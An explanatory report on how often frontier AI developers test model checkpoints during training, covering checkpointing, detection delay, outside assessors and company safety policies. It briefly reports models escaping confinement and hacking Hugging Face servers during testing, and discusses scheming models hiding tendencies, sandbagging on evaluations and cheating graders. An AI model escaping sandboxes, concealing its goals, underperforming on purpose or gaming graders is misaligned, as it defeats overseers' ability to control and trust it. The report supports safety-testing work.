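# How often to test a frontier AI model while it is being trained

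## What does it mean to test a model while it is still being trained?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current technology can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by their risk, as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Companies such as OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude) train these models over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During training they save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and they can test some of these for dangerous capabilities long before the model is complete.

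Each test takes computing power and staff time, and the model keeps changing while the developer waits for the result. Testing less often saves money, but the developer may go for weeks without knowing what its model can do. How often it needs to test depends mostly on whether a dangerous capability could appear between two tested checkpoints.

### How a training run works

A language model is a very long formula with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Before training these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The training program cuts a large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and works through them in batches. At every position the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, calculates how a small change in each parameter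 would have altered the error (this list of slopes is the gradient), and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

That is one update, and a training run consists of a great many. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, a practice called learning-rate annealing.

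The average error is the loss. Over N tokens of held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on, it is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.3; at 1/2 the loss falls to 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 10 and 2, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for each token. For Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

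Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, which is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

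Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news summary, reports some figures from Kaplan's article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 is at 0.902. The three score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Matching losses do not prove that models share one pretrained base, and a general index does not measure dangerous skills in particular. Still, a model tested during pretraining may be far weaker than the system it will become.

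### The example run

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). To make the arithmetic of test schedules concrete, this report uses an invented example run of 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) spread evenly over 100 days. The example run requires about 1.16e19 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 1e15 operations per second at the low numerical precision common in training, but real runs reach only part of that peak because chips wait for data and for one another. At 35% utilisation, the example run needs about 33,000 H100-class GPUs.

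At an assumed round price of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, those GPUs cost about 2 million dollars a day and 200 million for the whole run. One day is 1% of the run, or 1e24 FLOP. The daily cost would be about 1.6 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour and 3.2 million at 4 dollars. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

A training run of 1e26 FLOP is somewhat large by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is Anthropic's own account, and most laboratories keep their equivalent figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of OpenAI or Google.

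McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. One per cent of a run therefore adds more capability in a well-designed run than in a poorly designed one. To compare runs, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and elicitation

A checkpoint is a set of files that hold the value of every parameter at one moment. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that a hardware failure wipes out hours of work rather than the whole run. Staff can also load a copy onto other chips and test it while training continues. The copy doesn't change, so any result describes the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

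A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to find out whether it can do something. It usually consists of a series of questions or scenarios and an analysis of the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In a biological weapons example from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices carry out a simulation of a core sequence of steps with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Such policies, and some laws, also have rules on when to test.

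OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated the model like a chatbot and prompted it as a user would. Testers of agents set whole tasks and let the agent work, sometimes for hours. A raw pretrained checkpoint tends to do badly on both kinds of test, for reasons that may have little to do with what it has learned. It continues text and has had no training in following instructions or using tools. Given an exam question, it may write four more exam questions instead of an answer, because exam questions often appear in lists.

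Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. Testers put worked examples in the prompt, connect the model to tools, or fine-tune it briefly, which means training it further on a small, targeted data set. Without elicitation, a high score still shows that the model has the skill, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers failed to bring it out.

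METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives several reasons to test a model with enhancements rather than as is. Someone who steals the model could fine-tune it, and so could staff. Even if nobody steals the weights, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they will find. Outside evaluators may also worry that someone has modified the model to fail the tasks in their test.

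The budget for testing also affects the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software-engineering tasks and 78 hacking exercises with the time the task takes a human. Tasks that take humans longer took more tokens. A test with a fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what the model can do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test many checkpoints cheaply, because a skill that matters for safety, such as carrying an attack on a computer network through to the end, usually involves a long task.

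Good elicitation still leaves some doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results carry over beyond the test's specific settings.

### Where the delay comes from

Suppose the developer of the example run tests a checkpoint every 10 days (the evaluation interval) and needs 5 days to get a result (the evaluation lag). Both numbers are invented. Suppose also that the model crosses a capability threshold on day 33.

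| Day | What happens | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Staff save a checkpoint and start testing it | Nothing new |
| 33 | The model in training crosses the threshold | Nothing new |
| 35 | The result for the day-30 copy arrives: below the threshold | The day-30 copy was below the threshold |
| 40 | Staff save the next checkpoint and start testing it | Nothing new |
| 45 | The result for the day-40 copy arrives: above the threshold | The model crossed between day 30 and day 40 |

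Detection delay is the time between the crossing and the developer learning of it. Here it is 12 days, made up of a seven-day wait for the next tested checkpoint and a five-day evaluation lag. In that time the run has used another 1.2e25 FLOP, costing about $24 million, so the current model has been trained well beyond the one the developer tested. The reassuring result on day 35 is correct for the day-30 checkpoint but already out of date.

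If the crossing is equally likely at any moment, the wait for the next test averages half the interval and can last almost all of it. With an interval T and a lag L, the average delay is T/2 + L and the longest is T + L. For the schedule above, the average is 10 days and the longest is 15. Halving the interval to 5 days reduces these to 7.5 and 10 days, while halving the lag to 2.5 days reduces them to 7.5 and 12.5. If the worst case matters most, testing more often is better than testing faster in this example, though it also costs more.

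The formulas assume that a test always catches a crossing. If the day-40 test misses it, the delay grows by one full interval between tests. The formulas also assume that training continues during the test. A developer can instead halt the run until the result arrives, which leaves the chips idle.

The same lag covers a larger share of a shorter run. A run of 2e25 FLOP on the same hardware would finish in 20 days, so a lag of 5 days would cover a quarter of it. If most Claude models do need less than 1e26 FLOP, a schedule set in calendar days could provide many tests during the example run but only a few during many actual runs.

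### Why not test only at the end

UK AISI describes testing a system at intervals throughout its life, whenever the risk may have grown enough to be worth monitoring. One trigger for a test is a model in training beating the previous best on general benchmarks. The case for testing this early is that a model can be dangerous before its release. If public release were the only danger, one thorough test shortly before it would be enough.

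Theft is the simplest case. A thief who copies the checkpoint files has the model and needs nothing more from the developer, who cannot monitor a copy on someone else's computers. The thief can also fine-tune the copy, which is one reason METR wants testers to fine-tune the models they test. In the example run, a developer that tests only on day 100 would already have held weights above the threshold for 67 days, with whatever security it considered adequate for a harmless model.

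Staff also use models for work inside the company. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. That count does not separate released models from unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. It describes the November model as markedly more capable than Anthropic's best public model.

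Anthropic evidently regards this kind of use as a risk. It has introduced a 14-day wait after training, during which nobody may use a new model to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). The wait does not cover a copy that staff use before training ends.

Agents can also cause harm while developers are training and testing them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped confinement and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment. OpenAI conceded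 that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Changing how often a model is tested does not shorten the time between a warning and the developer's response.

On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, claimed that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident and others like it, because they arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test of the finished model cannot prevent something that happened before the model was finished. It is less clear whether testing earlier checkpoints would have prevented the incident. The breach happened during testing, and more frequent testing means more sessions in which capable agents run with tools, and each session needs secure confinement. Apollo's remedy is accordingly broader than a testing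 schedule. It wants embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) had set out the reasoning behind this. It focuses on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while concealing its intentions or capabilities from them. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if its developers cannot understand its reasoning and it avoids visible misbehaviour while they can still oversee it. Either condition might fail midway through post-training and hold by the end, because further training can hide a tendency. Tests of intermediate checkpoints would then catch a tendency that the final one no longer shows. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether this happens, and it has a stake in the answer because it plans to carry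 out such assessments itself.

The argument for testing during training applies more strongly to tendencies than to capabilities. A model that can plan a cyberattack on day 60 can usually still do so on day 100, so a final test would probably find the skill, but too late to address the risks of earlier theft or internal use. A final test could miss the skill if the model deliberately underperforms. Earlier scores help check for this, because evaluators can investigate why the day-100 copy fails a task that the day-60 copy solved.

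Apollo Research also expects no delay to releases, because evaluators can examine checkpoints in parallel with training. That is a fair point for a study of how tendencies develop, but parallel testing for a capability threshold has the problem shown in the table above, because the model keeps improving while the test runs.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will see "selected" training checkpoints. If these are far apart in training, the tests would miss a tendency that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

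## How often are checkpoints saved, and which ones are tested?

Developers save thousands of checkpoints during a large run, keep a small share of them, and run dangerous-capability tests on a handful of those. Outside assessors can test only checkpoints that still exist, and they usually see one or two.

### Saving against hardware failure

Engineers save checkpoints often because hardware fails often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, an average of one every 186 minutes, during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The GPUs all work on the same update, so one broken chip can halt the run. Engineers then restart from the last checkpoint and lose any progress made since.

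Saving more often means losing less work at each failure, but each save also takes time. In 1974 John W. Young published a rule for balancing the two:

saving interval = √(2 × write time × mean time between failures)

The rule is an approximation that works well when saving a checkpoint takes much less time than the average gap between failures. If each save stops training for one minute, Meta's average of one failure every 186 minutes gives a checkpoint interval of √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

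The example run uses about twice as many GPUs. If failures rise in proportion, one occurs every 92 minutes and the best interval between saves falls to about 14 minutes. A 100-day run would then have more than 10,000 saves, spaced about 0.01% of the run apart. Saving would take up about 7% of the running time, which costs about $140,000 a day. Engineers therefore shorten the pause by copying the model to ordinary memory within seconds and writing it to disk while training continues. With a 10-second pause, Young's rule gives an interval of under 6 minutes.

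A developer that tests every 10 days therefore has at least 1,000 saved copies to choose from between tests. Young's rule, though unrelated to safety, means that a developer can decide how often to test without worrying about how often to save.

### Which copies survive

The size of a checkpoint depends on what it is for. Testers need only the parameters, which take up 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. Resuming training also requires the optimiser state. For Adam, the most common family of update methods, this consists of two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At four bytes each, these take up 8 terabytes. Training programs usually keep the parameters at four bytes too, which adds 4 terabytes, so a full checkpoint is about 12 terabytes, six times the size of the copy that testers need.

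If the example run trained a model of this size and kept every full save, the saves would fill about 127,000 terabytes, more than half of the storage system that Meta built for Llama 3. So engineers typically keep the last few full checkpoints and overwrite the rest. They keep several because some faults corrupt the numbers without stopping the run, and staff may not notice until several saves later. At longer intervals, they also save a permanent copy. The training code for OLMo, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has separate settings for temporary and permanent saves.

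Keeping more copies for testing would be cheap. Saving one weights-only copy per day of the example run would take 200 terabytes, or about 4,000 dollars a month at an assumed 20 dollars per terabyte. Security is the harder problem, because each archived copy is another complete model that could be stolen.

An archive does help when a test comes back positive. In the earlier example, staff learned on day 45 that the model had crossed a threshold between day 30 and day 40. With daily copies, they could test day 35 next, keep halving the interval that contains the crossing, and find the day it happened in at most four tests. This would not shorten the detection delay, but the developer would know which stored copies need stronger protection and on which days staff were working with a model above the threshold.

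### Open models with many checkpoints

Outsiders can study this kind of archive in a few open projects. An early one is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI built it so that others could study how models change during training. Each model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained model, ten come from updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are 1,000 updates apart. The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the start. A gap of 1,000 updates is 0.7% of a Pythia run, which would be about 17 hours of the example run.

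Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints for each of its first OLMo models in 2024. With Olmo 3, in November 2025, it also released checkpoints from post-training. Marin, an open project led from Stanford University, publishes its code, data and training logs as work proceeds. It released models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in 2025.

Researchers use these suites to trace when particular skills appear, but the models are small. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2e22 FLOP for the largest Pythia model and roughly 1e24 for the largest Olmo 3 model, which is 1% of the example run. The suites therefore have closely spaced checkpoints, but mostly of models too weak to have the dangerous skills in question. The developers of the strongest models publish almost nothing about how their checkpoints changed.

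### What developers test continually

Tracking loss takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already calculates it for every batch. Developers also run automatic benchmarks at regular points in the run, such as sets of exam questions or programming problems that a program can grade. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), the safety document released with the models, that it ran "scalable evaluations throughout training" and on intermediate post-trained checkpoints. Scalable evaluations need little human labour, so staff can repeat them on a new checkpoint if they have the computing time.

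Reinforcement learning provides another steady source of evidence, because the model constantly attempts tasks and staff can monitor the transcripts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company tracks flagged misbehaviour across training steps. This monitoring catches a model that cheats on its tasks, but it provides much weaker evidence about dangerous skills, since there will be no transcripts about virology if the training tasks don't include any.

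### Dangerous-capability suites

Tests for dangerous skills take more work, even when a computer does the grading. For o3, OpenAI used more than 100 hacking exercises and ran each one 16 times, or over 1,600 attempts for a single version of the model. It also built two simulated networks for the model to break into and tested the model on them without help, with hints and with partial solution code, for another 138 attempts. Also testing a version with web browsing or one without refusals multiplies the number of attempts.

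The model that a company plans to release is often the wrong one to test, because it may refuse to answer. In OpenAI's questions on how to create a biological threat, the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused to help with operational planning. "Helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had trained to answer without refusing, scored above 20% in every category. A developer that tested only the launch candidates would have measured their willingness to answer rather than their knowledge. Testing a checkpoint properly may therefore require some extra training first, and a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may need more.

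Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes evaluations throughout training on several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Neither this account nor OpenAI's for o3 gives the number of snapshots or how far into training each one was taken, so readers can't work out the interval between evaluations or tell whether a skill could have gone unnoticed for two days or two months.

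According to a summary of its system card entitled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model it chose not to release publicly. It based its final judgement on the release candidates and on trends during training, though the last snapshots seem to have mattered most. This is a sensible use of early tests, because a steady rise in score over five snapshots is more informative than a single final score. The approach doesn't commit Anthropic to testing at any particular interval.

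### What outside testers receive

Until recently, outside tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI has described giving testers early checkpoints, some with fewer safety measures, and giving several organisations access to the model's written reasoning. Both accounts can be true, because "early" usually means a few weeks before release.

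The table draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. He or she used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published access times and only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model and release date | Tester | Checkpoints received | First access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's outside red teamers | Various snapshots from different stages of training | About 10 weeks |
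| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Number not stated | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | One early snapshot | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Number not stated | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two, two days apart | 12 days |

Except for red teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, all testers in the table first got access to a model in the four weeks before its release, when pretraining would normally be long over. Testers also had less working time than the first-access dates suggest. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days.

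Two checkpoints a few days apart can show whether a late change to the training made the model better or worse, but not when it acquired a skill. Even when testers receive several versions, the published results may not compare them. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave red teamers multiple checkpoints of each model, then grouped them in the results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a more useful design from July 2026, which compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints and with other recent OpenAI models. For the same model, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

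An early checkpoint can be more capable than a later one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Post-training changes that improve one behaviour can weaken other skills. Developers therefore can't assume that the last checkpoint is the most capable, and a thief or staff member with access to the archive could choose a stronger one.

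METR has also tried choosing which models to test by date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a release is due. This covers the risk from internal use better than testing before each release, but a company can still train a new model between exercises.

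### Outside access during training

Apollo Research's July 2026 proposal for training-run assessments describes three levels of access, the first of which is access to checkpoints. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. In the stronger version, the evaluator queries the checkpoints directly and can follow up on odd results. Apollo prefers the second version but wants developers to start piloting the first right away. Its tests would look for scheming, but a developer could run an outside evaluator's hacking tests on ten checkpoints in the same way. The drawback for capability testing is that, with a fixed set of tests, the evaluator can't try a better prompt when the model fails.

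The second level is the training data, including the tasks and transcripts from reinforcement learning. Apollo suggests that the two sides find a pair of checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and that the developer start by sharing only the data used between them. This works only if the developer has saved checkpoints at short intervals.

Apollo's third level is a record of the developer's own decisions. Developers seldom run post-training straight through. If a model learns to cheat its graders, staff may fix the grader, go back to a checkpoint from before the cheating started and train again from there. A reassuring test result from the abandoned branch is then weak evidence about the released model. Outsiders need the record to know which tested checkpoints the released model descends from.

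Developers object that all this exposes trade secrets, since competitors could train imitations on large numbers of reasoning transcripts. Apollo proposes running the tests on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave. It concedes that this can't protect an algorithm that can be described in a sentence or two, because an evaluator can't unlearn it.

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 go some way towards these levels. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company promised assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ between the four assessors:

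- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. As thezvi quotes the terms, METR may sample relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research gets records of training interventions along with its selected checkpoints, so it receives part of the third level of its own proposal.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results on internal-only models, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that the access is not "employee-level".
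- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo's team interviews. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support much of this criticism. Disclosure is a partial remedy. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team may publicly explain the limits of its work, so it can at least report if it finds that its checkpoints were too far apart.

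The arrangement changes little for dangerous-capability testing. The assessors are looking at models' tendencies, monitoring, and the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. As OpenAI has described them, the terms give outsiders no say in which checkpoints go through the hacking and biology tests, or how far apart those checkpoints are.

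## How often do safety policies and laws require testing?

OpenAI once promised to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. All three have since loosened their wording. The EU, California and New York laws on frontier models don't set an interval for tests during training either.

### The first numbers

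Anthropic was the first company to commit to a testing schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 required it to test for the next level of dangerous capability "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". The company also had to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and the tests had to include fine-tuning the model.

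In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This would always include testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI's short public summary, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, mentioned only the doubling. thezvi worried that a company could treat such requirements as boxes to tick. That is easier to do with a numerical threshold than with a promise to catch every non-trivial change.

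Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) had the widest spacing between tests and the weakest wording. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

All three space tests by ratios of compute rather than fixed increments. That makes sense if each doubling of compute improves a model by roughly the same amount, as is about true for loss. It also means that the number of days between tests grows during the run.

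### The rules on the example run

The example run uses compute at a constant rate, so with a fixed recipe its total compute doubles whenever the number of days doubles. The table counts back from a test on the last day.

| Rule | Last four tests (day) | Last untested stretch | Compute spent in it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2x | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 5e25 FLOP | $100 million |
| Every 4x | 1.6, 6.3, 25, 100 | 75 days | 7.5e25 FLOP | $150 million |
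| Every 6x | 0.5, 2.8, 16.7, 100 | 83 days | 8.3e25 FLOP | $167 million |

If a rule requires a test at every k-fold increase, the last gap between tests is 1 − 1/k of the whole run, however long the run is. Most of the tests fall in the early days, when the model is weakest. Under the 6x rule, the developer tests three times in the first 17 days and then not again until the end.

The clauses that require a test every three months help a little. A 100-day run would include one such test, or at most two. If one fell on day 60, the longest gap between tests under the 4x rule would shrink from 75 days to 40. A 50-day run might not include any.

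The table overstates how often the rules require testing, because it counts from the first day of training, while a developer would normally count from the last model it tested. Suppose that model had an effective compute of 4e25, and that the example run uses a recipe twice as efficient, so each operation counts double. The new model then passes the old one on day 20, reaches twice its effective compute on day 40 and four times on day 80, and finishes at five times. The 2x rule requires tests on days 40 and 80, the 4x rule requires one on day 80, and the 6x rule requires none during the run. With the old recipe, the run would finish at only 2.5 times the old model's effective compute, so the 4x rule would not require a test either.

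### Why four?

In forum discussions of Anthropic's policy, one reader asked why the company had picked 4x. The reader accepted that proper testing takes a lot of work, but thought a great deal could go unnoticed within a fourfold gap at very large scale, and wanted to know what a model with three times GPT-4's training compute could do. Another doubted that a developer could test continually during training without making the run too slow or expensive, given the fine-tuning involved.

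In its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it might overshoot a dangerous level between tests, so it set its tests to trigger at a warning level below the dangerous one. It aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute between the two levels, larger than the 4x between tests, so that training could continue while staff ran the evaluations.

Suppose staff on the example run test on day 16 and the model crosses the warning level just afterwards. The next test is due at four times the compute, on day 64. The model reaches the dangerous level at about six times, on day 96, which leaves 32 days to finish the test and act on it. That is ample with a five-day evaluation lag. But if the model becomes dangerous at only 3x the compute of the warning level, it does so on day 48, more than two weeks before the next test. The 4x testing interval therefore depends on the 6x estimate, and Anthropic offered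 no measurement to support that estimate. A sympathetic commenter under Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an Anthropic researcher's defence of the policy, listed "assume continuity" among the policy's ingredients. A buffer protects the developer if dangerous skills grow smoothly with compute, but it may not if they appear suddenly.

A critic in the same thread complained instead that the 22-page policy contained few firm commitments. One was to run tests at least every 4x, but Anthropic had not specified which tests. A defender replied that nobody yet knew how to write a good list of specific tests, so Anthropic could hardly be blamed for not having one. Both points seem right to me, but the critic's matters more for a schedule, since a company can meet any interval with a weak test.

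### Who measures effective compute?

All of these rules depend on the developer's estimate about its own model. Staff usually train a series of smaller models with the same reference recipe, plot their losses against compute, and fit a trend line. They then measure a new model's loss and use the line to estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach that loss. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave loss on a test set as an example of what to track.

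Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the reference recipe's loss by 0.02, and the new model's loss is 0.04 below that of the last tested model. That improvement equals two doublings of compute, or exactly 4x, so a test is due. If staff instead estimate that each doubling lowers the loss by 0.025, the same improvement equals 1.6 doublings, or about 3x, and no test is due. Few outsiders could check which estimate is right, because developers rarely publish their loss curves.

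Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, says that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, a run that uses the same raw compute 18 months later counts as a 4x increase in effective compute. Hillebrandt adds that a developer can measure raw compute precisely, but the gain from a new algorithm or data set is much harder to predict.

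Post-training creates a bigger gap. An estimate based on loss alone would give GPT-4o and the far more capable o1 about the same effective compute, so none of the three ratios would trigger a new test. The three-month clauses were meant to cover capability gains like this.

### What replaced the numbers

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it kept the 4x threshold but raised the time limit from three to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A forum post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, quotes the company's explanation that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. The post calls the new rule weaker than the original. It considered six months fine at the time, but not once models come closer to being dangerous and progress speeds up.

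Anthropic's reason could well be sound. As an invented example, suppose a hurried test misses a real crossing half the time, a careful one misses it a tenth of the time, and misses are independent. Leaving out the evaluation lag, the average detection delay is half an interval plus one interval for every expected miss. Hurried tests every three months give 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months, while careful tests every six months give 3 + 0.7 = 3.7 months. Hurried tests would have the shorter delay if they missed only a quarter of the time. Six months is also longer than the whole example run, so under the time limit alone a model could go through all of its training without a test.

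Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the fixed testing schedule with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must have evidence for each report, but it decides which snapshots to test and when.

OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* ties testing to three cases instead: new frontier models meant for release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep up. A testing schedule based on compute doesn't suit that kind of progress well. But the framework also requires safeguards during development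 for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can't apply those safeguards on time unless it tests during development, and the framework doesn't specify how often to do so.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework again after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power regulators rely on similar arguments. OpenAI described the idea as an aspiration.

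OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the main protection is containment in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Alignment tests come with internal deployment. Stage reviews are a good way to stop an untested model from reaching staff or customers, but a poor way to find out when a model became dangerous, because all 100 days of the example run could fall within the research stage. Anthropic's 14-day wait before internal use has the same limitation.

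Google DeepMind also removed the numerical testing intervals from its framework. By version 3.0, in September 2025, it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability.

Some other companies still set specific testing intervals. The South Korean internet company Naver promises tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and Microsoft repeats its tests at least every six months, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months. None of the three has been among the leading frontier developers, and only Naver's promise would guarantee a test during the example run.

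### Marks for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring required judgement.

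Anthropic scored 100% on evaluation frequency, as the only company to specify both a time interval and a change in compute. Naver scored 90%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine of the same twelve companies as covering evaluation frequency. At least four of those nine must be among the seven low scorers, which would make sense if many companies mention timing without committing to any.

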